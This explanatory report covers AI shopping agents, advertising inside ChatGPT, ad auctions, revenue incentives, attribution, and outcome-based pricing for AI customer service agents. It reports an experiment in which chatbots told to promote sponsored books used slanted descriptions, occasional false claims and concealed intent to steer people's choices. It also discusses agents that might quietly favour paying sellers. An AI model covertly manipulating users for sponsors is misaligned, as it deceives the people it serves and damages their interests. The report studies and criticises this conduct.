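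How much this matters in practice depends on how the agent shops. The experiments showed agents two or eight products on a page and gave them nowhere else to look. A good agent could check a best-seller claim against other shops, look for the expert review that a listing mentions, or ask its user another question. None of these experiments measured whether these steps would protect the shopper, and Visa's results suggest that agents often don't even ask the user questions.

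## How does advertising work when an assistant does the choosing?

An advert needs someone to see it. ChatGPT's adverts appear below answers that people read, and OpenAI sells them much as Google sells search adverts. By early December 2026 they were earning money at a rate of $3 billion a year. An agent that chooses and buys without showing its owner the options has nobody to show adverts to, so its maker would have to earn money some other way, and some of those ways would work against the shopper's interests.

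### The search auction

Google runs an auction whenever a search could carry adverts. Each advertiser states the most it would pay for a click. Google predicts how likely each advert is to get one, multiplies the two numbers, and ranks the adverts by the result. The real system weighs other things too, but this is the core. Suppose three sellers bid on the word "showerhead":

| Seller | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Bid × chance |
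|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom specialist | $2.00 | 5% | 10 cents |
| Hardware chain | $3.00 | 3% | 9 cents |
| Luxury brand | $4.00 | 1% | 4 cents |

The specialist wins with the lowest bid because Google earns money only when someone clicks, and people rarely click on the luxury brand. The specialist pays just enough to stay ahead of the hardware chain. At its 5% click rate, that is $1.80 a click, or an average of 9 cents each time the ad appears.

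If an agent reads the results instead of a person and skips the adverts, the predicted chance of a click is zero, so all three scores are zero however high the bids are.

An agent might open the adverts anyway, but then a click would no longer be a sign of interest. If the specialist makes $20 on a showerhead and one in ten human visitors buys one, a click is worth $2. ChatGPT drew on 65 web pages to answer Cadwallader's showerhead question. If an agent clicked through to that many shops and bought from one, the average click would be worth 31 cents, and sellers would cut their bids to match.

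Ad auctions could survive by predicting how agents, rather than people, respond to ads, since a high position on the page usually helps a product with agents too, even when the listing is tagged as sponsored. Sellers would then be buying influence over a shopper's own agent, which the shopper would not want.

### How an advert gets into ChatGPT

ChatGPT's adverts avoid this problem for now because a person reads the conversation. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), only logged-in adults on the free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan, see them. OpenAI also tries to exclude anyone it believes is under 18.

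To advertise in ChatGPT, a company supplies a title, a short text, a picture and a link, and sets a maximum bid. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. The advertiser writes a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations where its product might be relevant, instead of buying keywords. The hint guides the matching but does not guarantee a match.

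OpenAI explains the rest in an engineering blog post, *Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey*, which EconoTimes summarised in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Suppose someone on the free plan says the shower in their old flat is weak and asks what to do.

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It can take in several turns of the conversation, as Osmundson notes, and not only the last message. If the user allows personalised adverts, it also uses signals from the rest of their ChatGPT activity.
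2. It searches an index of adverts for likely matches, such as high-pressure showerheads, pumps and plumbers.
3. A language model trained for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidates from these.
4. Filters remove adverts that break OpenAI's policies, miss the advertiser's chosen audience, have run out of budget or duplicate another.
5. An auction decides which advert wins and what it costs. The language model has no say in the price.
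6. A last check can still drop an advert that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise a card marked as sponsored appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction that another model has written.

OpenAI calls its ad auction a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". *What Is LLM Ad Infrastructure?* (Lapis, 2026) explains that the platform multiplies each bid by a score for how well the advert fits the conversation. In a simple version, a showerhead maker that bids $3 a click and scores 0.9 for fit gets 2.7 points, while a homeware shop that bids $5 but scores 0.4 gets 2.0. The showerhead maker wins and pays $2.22 a click, the lowest price at which it would still match the shop's points.

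The models and code that write ChatGPT's answers are separate from the advertising system, so a fault in that system does not delay a reply. OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence answers and that advertisers never see private conversations. Advertisers get totals for views, clicks, spending and sales. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that they do not see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their adverts, and that OpenAI has no plans to share those queries.

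### An advert below a good answer

Unlike a search advert, which competes with other links, a ChatGPT advert competes with a finished recommendation in the paragraph above it. Alex Yip of the analytics company AppsFlyer told AdExchanger that a paid placement may not appeal to someone once the model has listed the best options and prices, and suggested that advertisers attach a discount.

This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to make answers slightly less useful, because someone whose question is settled has less reason to click an advert than someone left with three possibilities. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that the biggest worry had always been adverts influencing what the chatbot writes, and quoted OpenAI's assurance that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". An OpenAI executive also told reporters that adverts "do not influence the core organic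 model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

The separate code is a safeguard against an advertiser paying to change a particular answer. It does less to stop managers from gradually favouring a style of answer because it earns more from adverts. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because answers change with every model update for many other reasons.

New formats are also bringing adverts closer to the conversation. OpenAI has tested adverts that feature several advertisers at once, according to MarTech, and in October it announced picture adverts that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents. Clicking one of these adverts starts a conversation with an agent that the advertiser has sponsored, so someone who had been asking ChatGPT for impartial advice about showerheads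 could end up putting the same questions to an agent working for a showerhead company.

### How fast the business has grown

OpenAI began showing adverts to American users in February 2026, according to *OpenAI COO says ads will be ‘an iterative process’* (Mehta, 2026). In May it added pay-per-click pricing and a self-service tool, Ads Manager, which it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). Small firms could then buy adverts without an agency. By 31 August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers, it wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

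| When | Run rate of ChatGPT adverts |
|---|---|
| Early spring 2026 | over $100 million |
| 31 August 2026 | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

The last two figures come from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, whose remarks EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate After Cyber Monday* (2026). Advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, so the rate may fall in January.

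Reports of the spring figure differ. Axios wrote that OpenAI had "banked" more than $100 million in six weeks, whereas EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT ads* described the $100 million as annualised revenue. EMARKETER's version fits the later figures better, because $100 million in six weeks would mean an annual run rate of nearly $900 million by March, leaving almost no growth before August.

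Run rates also overstate advertising revenue for 2026. If the rate rose in a straight line between the dates in the table and then held at $3 billion for the rest of the year, adverts would bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026. OpenAI had been aiming for about $2.5 billion from adverts this year and about $100 billion in 2030, according to Aesop Academy (2026). OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so adverts would supply less than 3% of the total.

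Google's adverts brought in about $295 billion in 2025, according to the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's $3 billion a year is about 1% of that, though it grew from nothing in only ten months. Axios cites an EMARKETER forecast that adverts in AI search will grow from 0.7% of American search advertising to 13.6% in 2029, but that includes AI search at Google and Microsoft.

### Do the adverts work?

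MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT adverts, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate. During the pilot, a critic told Digiday that neither advertisers nor OpenAI knew what a ChatGPT user was worth. The critic argued that when Google launched, advertisers could see how many people searched for each term and price the opportunity from the first day.

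OpenAI has answered with examples from its measurement partners, which Newsroom America lists in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion Weekly Users* (2026). WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT than it did on average across paid search. At Dose, a wellness brand, new customers made 67% of the extra purchases. At Portland Leather, a leather-goods seller, 93% of the visitors from adverts were new.

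The examples are encouraging, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI to test ads during ChatGPT image generation in US this month*, rightly asked what they leave out. None includes the amount spent. A small budget usually reaches the most promising customers first, so a low cost per customer in a trial may not last when the budget grows. New visitors may also not become buyers, and OpenAI chose which advertisers to present.

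OpenAI also cited an online shop that got $3 of sales for every $1 it spent on adverts over 28 days. Whether that is profitable depends on the shop's margins. A shop that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods would make 90 cents for each dollar of advertising, so it would lose money unless the customers came back.

OpenAI also appears to have more advertising space than advertisers want to fill. According to The Information, it has made deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software places adverts on websites, to sell ChatGPT's unused space. Unused space is normal for a young advertising business, but it holds prices down. If only one seller bids for a conversation about showerheads, a second-price auction has no second bid to push up the price.

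### What the other assistants do

Google puts adverts in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. According to *LLM Ads Explained*, advertisers reach both through the search campaigns they already run, so Google does not have to recruit new ones. In about May 2026, Coinlive described Google as cautious about these placements and noted that the separate Gemini app still had no adverts. Google has less need to hurry than OpenAI because it already earns a great deal from its search page.

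Anthropic has kept adverts out of its consumer products. It promoted this in a series of Super Bowl commercials in February, the month ChatGPT began showing adverts. Critics can reply that an ad-free policy costs Anthropic less because it has concentrated on selling to businesses. Perplexity, the AI search company, is the only company here to have tried adverts and then dropped them.

Amazon barred OpenAI's crawler from its shop while becoming the top retail buyer of adverts inside ChatGPT, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment*. On 10 September, Amazon also started selling ChatGPT's advertising space to selected American advertisers, with Delta Vacations among the first to test it. Hale (2026), in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*, describes this as opening ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers. Amazon brings the advertisers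 and manages their campaigns, while OpenAI decides which advert appears, when and to whom.

Amazon's choices are less contradictory than they look. Buying adverts in ChatGPT brings its users to Amazon, where Amazon can show them sponsored listings, whereas letting OpenAI read the catalogue would help those users decide without visiting. Amazon can also earn money by selling adverts in ChatGPT conversations, even when the shopper buys elsewhere.

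### What a persuasive assistant can do

None of these companies says it lets advertisers pay to influence the wording of its answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what would happen if a company allowed this.

Researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

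Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot, which ran on one of five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All four showed the chatbot's suggestions in a row with the sponsored book first.

| Version of the shop | People | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books |
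|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade and hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to a neutral chatbot made no reliable difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books nearly tripled that share compared with search. All five models were about equally persuasive.

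For the last column, the researchers asked people whether the shop had favoured any products and, if so, which. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those whose chatbot hid its intentions reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had pushed.

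The chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, but what they wrote about the other books seems to have mattered more. They added doubts and caveats to unsponsored books, or described them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations in which the chatbots did this more were more likely to end with the choice of a sponsored book, but the link may not be causal because the chatbots decided when to do it. Outright false claims were rare but did occur.

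Telling participants from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and marking those books "Sponsored", did little to change their choices. The share who chose a sponsored book was 55.5% with labels and 61.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels may still have an effect, since a rough calculation from the published margins of error shows that the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The comparison is also weaker than one between groups formed at the same time, because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with different recruits. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the labelled chatbot about twice as effective as the search page.

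After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion created real conviction. But in every version, most people preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so another reading is that few cared much about the choice, which would have made them easy to persuade. The test may also be too coarse to detect regret.

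When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with search. People seem to object more to hidden promotion by a chatbot than on a search page, which gives an assistant's owner some reason to avoid being caught doing it.

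The experiment covered one cheap product in a single session, and the researchers asked people not to look the books up elsewhere. A shopper spending $900 on a washing machine would probably check other sources. On the other hand, sponsorship in the experiment was random, while a real advertiser could promote products to the people most likely to want them.

ChatGPT's present format is closest to the experiment's neutral chatbot, and the results for that chatbot support OpenAI's design. But OpenAI may be giving up sponsored sales by keeping it. If the results carried over, an assistant that argued for its sponsors could sell more than twice as many of their products as one that only put them first, and most users would not notice the change.

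### Adverts, commissions and subscriptions

The temptation depends partly on how the assistant earns its money. If limescale is causing the weak shower in the earlier example, the best advice is to soak the showerhead in vinegar overnight, which costs almost nothing.

| Source of income | What the vinegar advice earns | What recommending a $60 showerhead earns | Main risk for the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
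| Adverts at $3 a click | $3 if the person clicks anyway | $3 if the person clicks | Answers that leave people still looking |
| A 5% commission | Nothing | $3 | Advice to buy, and to buy the dearer product |
| A subscription | The same fee | The same fee | Too little effort on each request |

An assistant funded by adverts earns money when people click on them, even if they buy nothing. It earns the most when people ask about topics that interest advertisers and still have something to look up after reading the answer. Its income also depends on the advertisers, who may dislike criticism of their products.

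An assistant paid by commission earns only when a sale goes through, so it has a reason to find something the person will buy and keep. This is better than paying for clicks. But the commission also rewards recommending a purchase over a repair, and a $60 showerhead over an equally good $40 one. If some shops pay 10% and others nothing, it rewards sending people to the shops that pay. Instant Checkout showed how easily this bias can arise, because enabling it could rank a seller above rivals with the same item, despite OpenAI's promise of no preference.

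A subscription comes closest to rewarding accurate recommendations, because the fee is the same whichever product the assistant recommends. But every page the assistant reads costs the company money, so a company that charges a flat fee gains by checking five shops instead of 65, and the subscriber cannot easily tell. The company also can't serve people who won't or can't pay unless it funds a free version in some other way.

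In practice, companies mix these sources of revenue. OpenAI sells subscriptions, business software and adverts, and for now takes no commission on purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Selling both adverts and an ad-free plan gives a company another incentive to show adverts, because the more tiresome they become on the free plan, the better the ad-free plan looks. The company may therefore profit from adverts even when nobody clicks on them.

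### When the agent also buys

All of these conflicts get worse when the agent makes the purchase. In a chat, the person sees both the advert and the advice, and can follow the advice, ignore the advert, or ask about a product the assistant left out. When an agent chooses, the shopper doesn't see which products it rejected. Someone buying a showerhead sees one model, its price and a request for a fingerprint to approve the purchase, and can't tell that the agent briefly considered a cheaper one and dismissed it.

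A "Sponsored" label lets readers discount what follows, though in the book experiment even readers who saw the label rarely did so. If nobody reads the list, the label loses that purpose because it can inform only the agent, which works for the company that took the sponsor's money. An honest notice would have to appear on the approval screen and state that a seller had paid to influence the choice and what the agent would have bought otherwise.

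Commercial pressure also grows, because when no person sees the adverts, an assistant's owner can charge sellers only for what the agent does, such as considering their product, ranking it higher or buying it. Charging every seller the same commission would be the least harmful option. Owners would be most tempted to charge for ranking, because it is the closest substitute for search advertising auctions, and sellers would then be paying to influence the agent's decision.

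OpenAI has not yet had to face this directly, because its pricing happens to keep its shopping agent separate from its advertising. Only Pro subscribers can use ChatGPT Wallet, and they see no adverts. If the wallet reaches the free plan, users there would hand their shopping to an agent whose maker earns its money from sellers.

Competition might discourage such an agent from favouring sponsors, because people who notice it can switch to an assistant that carries no adverts. But this works only if they notice, and fewer than one in four did in the book experiment, even though they could see every option and had only just finished choosing. Tests like the shop that the ACES researchers built could detect favouritism for them. Anyone who can give the same request to several companies' agents, and vary which sellers are paying, could measure whether payment changes the choice.

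### Who pays for free access

OpenAI argues that adverts support free access to ChatGPT (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026) and help to spread the benefits of AI (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). When the adverts began, about 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users had a subscription, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Without another source of income, OpenAI would have to give the rest a worse service or none, and many of them live in countries where $20 a month is a lot of money.

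This is a strong argument, since a free assistant with a labelled card below the answer is better for most people than no assistant, but it is weaker as a description of 2026. A $3 billion advertising run rate is about $2.50 a year for each of 1.2 billion weekly users, while a $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. EMARKETER cites internal documents in which OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion this year. Subscribers, business customers and investors are paying for most of the free service, and OpenAI is betting that adverts will pay for it later.

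To reach $100 billion in 2030 with the same number of users, OpenAI would have to earn about $83 a year from each of them, over 30 times as much as now. More users, more countries and better matching would supply part of the increase. OpenAI could also help close the gap by charging sellers for what an agent chooses.

The argument that adverts fund free access justifies showing them to people who don't pay, but it doesn't justify letting them shape the advice those people get. Otherwise, paying customers would get advice that serves their own interests, while everyone else would get advice that partly serves the sellers.

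## What replaces clicks and time on site as a measure of success?

No single measure has replaced clicks and time on site yet. The main candidates are outcome metrics, which measure whether customers got what they came for, such as a finished task, a product they kept, a service they returned to, or a problem solved at a known cost. Some sellers of customer service software already charge by the solved case. But those sellers also define "solved", and companies that rely on advertising often earn less when customers finish sooner.

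### Why companies count attention

Visits, clicks and time spent are engagement metrics, or measures of attention. Publishers and platforms counted attention because they sold it to advertisers. A news site that kept a reader for ten minutes instead of five could show more adverts, and a search engine earned money each time someone clicked on an advert.

Shops wanted sales, but they also tracked visits, because visits cost almost nothing to record and more of them usually meant more sales. According to PYMNTS's *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT* (2026), retailers spent two decades trying to increase their traffic, and that goal shaped their budgets for search, adverts and social media.

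Visits also give faster feedback than sales. If a shop averages 1,000 visits and 30 sales a day, chance alone will typically push daily visits about 3% above or below average, and daily sales about 18%. So a manager who wants to know within days whether a new advert is working will look at visits.

Time on site has always been hard for a shop to interpret. Someone who spends ten minutes on a showerhead's page may be keen on it, or may be unable to find out whether it fits the pipe.

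All of these measures rely on the customer being the visitor. An agent may open one page for a few seconds, or read about the product in a feed without opening a page, while the customer never visits the site.

### A shop that loses visits and gains sales

Suppose agents take over most of the shopping at that showerhead shop. In the table's hypothetical figures, daily visits fall from 1,000 to 50 and the average visit shrinks from four minutes to 20 seconds. Daily sales rise from 30 to 35, and returns from each day's sales fall from 6 to 3.

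| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 50 | down 95% |
| Total time on site | about 67 hours | about 17 minutes | down more than 99% |
| Sales | 30 | 35 | up 17% |
| Conversion rate (sales per visit) | 3% | 70% | up 23-fold |
| Share of sales returned | 20% | 8.6% | down by more than half |
| Showerheads that customers kept | 24 | 32 | up 33% |

A manager who watches visits or time on site would see a collapse and might spend heavily on adverts to bring people back. The shop's conversion rate would be 23 times higher, although nobody has changed a page, because agents now do their comparing before they arrive and most of the remaining visits end in a purchase. Real figures have begun to move in this direction. PYMNTS reports that Shopify found shoppers who came from AI services were nearly 50% more likely to buy than those from unpaid search results.

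Sales and returns are closer to what the shop cares about. If it makes $20 on each showerhead that a customer keeps and loses $10 on each return, its daily profit rises from $420 to $610. One day's figures are weak evidence, because a shop that averages 30 sales a day will often sell 35 by luck. If the pattern held for a month, it probably wouldn't be luck.

The shop has also lost information that sales figures can't replace. When 970 visits a day ended without a sale, the shop could see which page people left from and guess, for example, that the delivery charge had put them off. Now only 15 visits a day end that way, and the shop can't see when an agent reads its feed and picks a rival's showerhead.

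### Who gets the credit for a sale?

A shop that counts its sales correctly still has to work out what caused them. Attribution means deciding which advert, site or recommendation gets the credit. The simplest rule, last-click attribution, gives all the credit to the last link or advert the buyer clicked.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak shower, sees a brand in the answer, searches for it on Google, clicks the brand's search advert and buys a $60 showerhead. Last-click attribution credits the full $60 to the advert and nothing to ChatGPT. The brand may then buy more search adverts, although this buyer was already looking for the brand and would probably have clicked an unpaid result without the advert.

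This rule was unreliable long before AI assistants. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) cites large field experiments in which the credit given to adverts differed from their true effect by a factor of about ten. Search and display adverts had often reached people who would have bought anyway.

Multi-touch attribution divides the credit among several steps. If the same buyer had clicked a social media advert on Monday and an email on Wednesday, each of the three clicks might get $20. The ChatGPT answer would still get nothing, because the brand has no record of it.

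*AI agents obscure advertisers’ view into customer journey data* (Adams, 2026) reports on a survey by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, and the research firm Advertiser Perceptions. In it, 39% of respondents who make decisions about measurement said they had lost data on what customers search for because of AI. Data on completed sales was less affected, but the steps between a first search and a sale had become harder to follow.

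When an agent places the order, last-click attribution can give the agent too much credit. An order through the Agentic Commerce Protocol includes the name of the company whose agent sent it, so ChatGPT would get all the credit for an order it placed, even if the shopper had asked for the brand by name after trying it at a friend's house.

### What a recommendation does for a brand

Iannelli and Ai's work on large retailers found that most people who visit a shop after an AI recommends it don't use the AI's link. *From Prompt to Purchase* examines whether a recommendation brings new people to a brand.

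The data again came from people who shared their web browsing and their AI conversations, this time with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small language model sorted each mention of a brand into a recommendation, a neutral mention or a warning. For the main result, Iannelli and Ai kept only people who had not searched for the brand, visited its site or opened a retailer's page for it in the week before the AI's answer. They then looked at what those people did in the seven days after it.

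Some of them would have come across the brand anyway. To allow for this, Iannelli and Ai again compared people's behavior with their own two, three and four weeks earlier. Those weeks, which they call placebo windows, show how often people looked up the brand before the answer could have influenced them.

| Within seven days, the person | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Earlier weeks | After a neutral mention |
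|---|---|---|---|---|
| searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| opened a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Out of every 100 recommendations, about four more led to a search for the brand, two more to a visit to its site and one more to a visit to a retailer's page. A neutral mention had less than half as much effect as a recommendation, so a brand that only counts how often AI answers name it will misjudge their value.

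Placebo windows don't rule out every other explanation. Someone who asks about running watches is probably thinking of buying one that week, and would look up watch brands more than usual whatever the assistant replied. Iannelli and Ai account for this with a same-category control: if an answer recommends Garmin and leaves out Polar, they also track whether the person looks up Polar. In this comparison, searches rose by 4.4 percentage points for recommended brands and 0.6 for omitted ones. Visits to the brands' own sites rose by 2.7 points against 0.3. For retailers' pages the gap was smaller, 0.8 against 0.3, and could be due to chance.

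The study also shows that a simpler method can overstate the effect of a mention. When Iannelli and Ai counted every mention of a brand, visits to the brand's site rose by 2.37 points in the following week. But visits had already been 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the mention. Many of these people were existing customers, asking about their Netflix downloads or a case for their Samsung phone. Subtracting the earlier rise and the change for unnamed brands left only about half a point. The simple count would have credited the assistant with nearly five times as many extra visits as the adjusted estimate.

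Comparing assistants can mislead in a similar way. ChatGPT's recommendations raised searches by 6.6 points and Gemini's by only 1.5, but among people who used both, the effects did not reliably differ. ChatGPT's users seem to be more active on the web in general, and were also more likely to look up fantasy creatures that the assistant had mentioned.

The study has two important limits. Iannelli and Ai did not observe purchases, so the closest measure they have to a sale is a visit to a retailer's page. They also did not assign recommendations at random, so something else might have prompted both the conversation and the search. For example, someone might hear a colleague praise a watch, ask an assistant about it and then search for it. This is less worrying because the effect was somewhat smaller, but still clear, when the assistant named a brand that the user had not mentioned.

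As with the retailer study, the result suits their employer, Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of measurement to brands. But they published the corrections that reduced their largest numbers.

### Retailers see only part of the purchase

A retailer has less data than Iannelli and Ai because it sees only its own site. PYMNTS reports that 45% of people who shop with AI have bought from a shop that was new to them. But more than half of those who have moved their product research from Amazon to AI still buy on Amazon. If an agent reads a small shop's page and the shopper then buys from Amazon, the small shop records a visit but no sale, and Amazon doesn't know what research came before the purchase.

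These gaps affect spending. PYMNTS's *Connecting AI Visits to Sales Could Sharpen Retail Investment* (2026) argues that retailers working to make their products visible to AI shoppers could invest on better evidence if they knew what happened after a visit. Without that information, a retailer has to guess whether to spend its next $10,000 on better product feeds or on search adverts.

Signed requests from agents and orders placed through a protocol would help a shop recognise an agent, but they would not show why the agent chose its product. A shop can still ask customers where they heard about it. Customers' memories are unreliable, but their answers can reveal a ChatGPT conversation that does not appear in any web log.

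A randomised test would better measure how much appearing in an assistant's answers adds to a brand's sales. The assistant's maker could leave the brand out of a random share of the answers in which it would normally appear, and the brand could compare its sales with and without the mention. Only the assistant's maker can run such a test, and it would have to make some answers worse on purpose.

### Four ways to measure an outcome

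An outcome metric avoids part of the attribution problem by asking whether the customer was well served, whoever sent them. Each of the main candidates can count a failure as a success:

| Metric | Who holds the data | A failure that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The agent's maker | The agent orders a showerhead that doesn't fit |
| Returns | The shop | The buyer dislikes the showerhead but can't face sending it back |
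| Repeat use | The agent's maker | The person comes back because the agent was preinstalled on their phone |
| Cost per solved problem | The business that pays for the agent | The customer gives up and goes away |

Counting completed tasks works best when a machine can check the result, such as whether a coding agent's program passes its tests. In shopping, an order is the obvious sign of completion, but sometimes the right result is no order. Visa's shopping test treated "buy nothing" as the correct decision in some cases.

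Returns are a good check on whether shoppers regret a purchase, because sending something back takes effort. Fang and colleagues used them to judge the extra purchases that AI tools had encouraged. Return rates are hard to compare across products, since people send back far more dresses than printer paper. A shop can also lower its return rate by making returns slower or more expensive. Companies that make agents could use the measure too, since OpenAI already asks shops that sell through its protocol to report refunds.

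Repeat use is a suitable measure of success for an assistant that people use for many kinds of task, but it doesn't help much in judging a single purchase, such as a showerhead, which most people go years without buying.

Cost per solved problem comes from businesses that pay for AI. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its finance chief Sarah Friar, calculates it by dividing everything a business spent on the work, including staff time, checking and repeated attempts, by the number of tasks that met the business's standard. Friar suggests sorting results into those ready to use, those that need correction and those a person has to finish.

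Suppose a shop uses AI to answer 100 customer emails, and an employee rewrites each bad answer at a cost of $4. A cheap model costs 10 cents an email and gets 60 right. The shop spends $10 on the AI and $160 on the employee, or $1.70 per solved email. A better model costs 50 cents an email and gets 90 right, for a total of $90, or 90 cents per solved email.

The ranking depends on someone checking the answers. If nobody does, all 100 emails count as solved for both models, and the cheaper model appears to cost 10 cents per solution, compared with 50 cents for the other.

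OpenAI has a commercial interest in this metric. According to Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026), its CFO, Friar, proposed it while companies were questioning their AI bills and sending work to cheaper models. The arithmetic is sound, but a business should use its own figures for how often each model gets the work right.

### Paying by the solved case

Outcome metrics have gone furthest in customer service, where sellers use them to set the bill. Intercom, a customer service software company, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023. Companies usually paid for such software by the "seat", meaning for each employee who used it. According to a case study by Stripe, whose software Intercom uses for billing, a client with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200 if Fin worked well, so Intercom's income would fall as its product improved. If Intercom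 had charged for every conversation, clients would also have paid for the ones where Fin failed.

Intercom charges by results instead. Its current price is $0.99 per outcome, with at most one outcome per conversation, according to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. What counts as an outcome is broader than a solved problem:

| How the conversation ends | Does the client pay? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
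| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| Fin follows a procedure that the client designed to end with a handover to staff | Yes |
| Fin decides that a potential buyer doesn't meet the client's criteria | Yes |
| Fin passes the customer to staff in other circumstances | No |
| The customer never replies to Fin's clarifying question | No |

Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that clients pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. But under Intercom's own terms, which determine the bill, clients also pay when the customer doesn't reply, which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution".

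Intercom originally charged only for resolutions. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* explains the change to "outcomes" by arguing that a handover can be the right result if the client wants one. That is reasonable up to a point, because Fin saves an employee some work if it collects the order number and a photograph of a cracked showerhead before passing the case on. But the client now pays for cases that staff still have to finish, and Intercom can report more outcomes without Fin solving any more problems.

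Intercom's rival Zendesk began charging by results in August 2024, with prices from $1.50 per automated resolution, according to IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*. Its test is stricter than Intercom's when a customer stops replying. In messaging, Zendesk counts a case only after 72 hours without activity, and only if an AI evaluation confirms that the reply was relevant, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made pay-per-resolution pricing available for its Agentforce Help Agent in July 2026.

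Companies that sell AI customer service agents have not settled on one way to charge for them. Intercom's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison* finds five pricing models among seven sellers, and some sellers still charge for each conversation.

Most reported results come from the companies selling the agents. Zendesk's agents resolve more than 60% of its own support cases without staff, and 47% of those at the streaming service BritBox, according to Futurum's *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents & Outcome Pricing*. In the Bloomberg Intelligence podcast *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model*, Des Traynor discusses a target of 60–70% for Intercom's agent, Fin. These percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each company defines a resolution differently and its clients' customers ask different questions.

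Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* agrees that paying for verified resolutions brings the seller's interests closer to the client's. It adds that Zendesk has yet to prove how autonomous its system for learning from past cases is.

### Who decides that a case is solved?

The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out that naming the outcome is much easier than getting buyer and seller to agree on what counts as a resolution and what evidence proves it.

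The main difficulty is that a customer who leaves without asking for more help may be satisfied or may have given up. Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop, and Fin, Intercom's AI customer service agent, passes 400 of them to staff. Another 500 leave satisfied, and 100 give up. Under its terms, Intercom would count 600 resolutions and charge $594. Fin solved only 500 problems, so the shop would pay about $1.19 for each. If the 100 unhappy customers then telephone the shop, it would also pay staff to deal with their problems.

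Traynor distinguishes resolution from "deflection", which means keeping customers away from staff whether or not they got help. A rule that counts silence as resolution can reward deflection. The seller earns 99 cents when a customer gives up but nothing when the customer asks for a person, so it gains if the button for reaching staff is hard to find. The shop may like that too, because it saves on staff.

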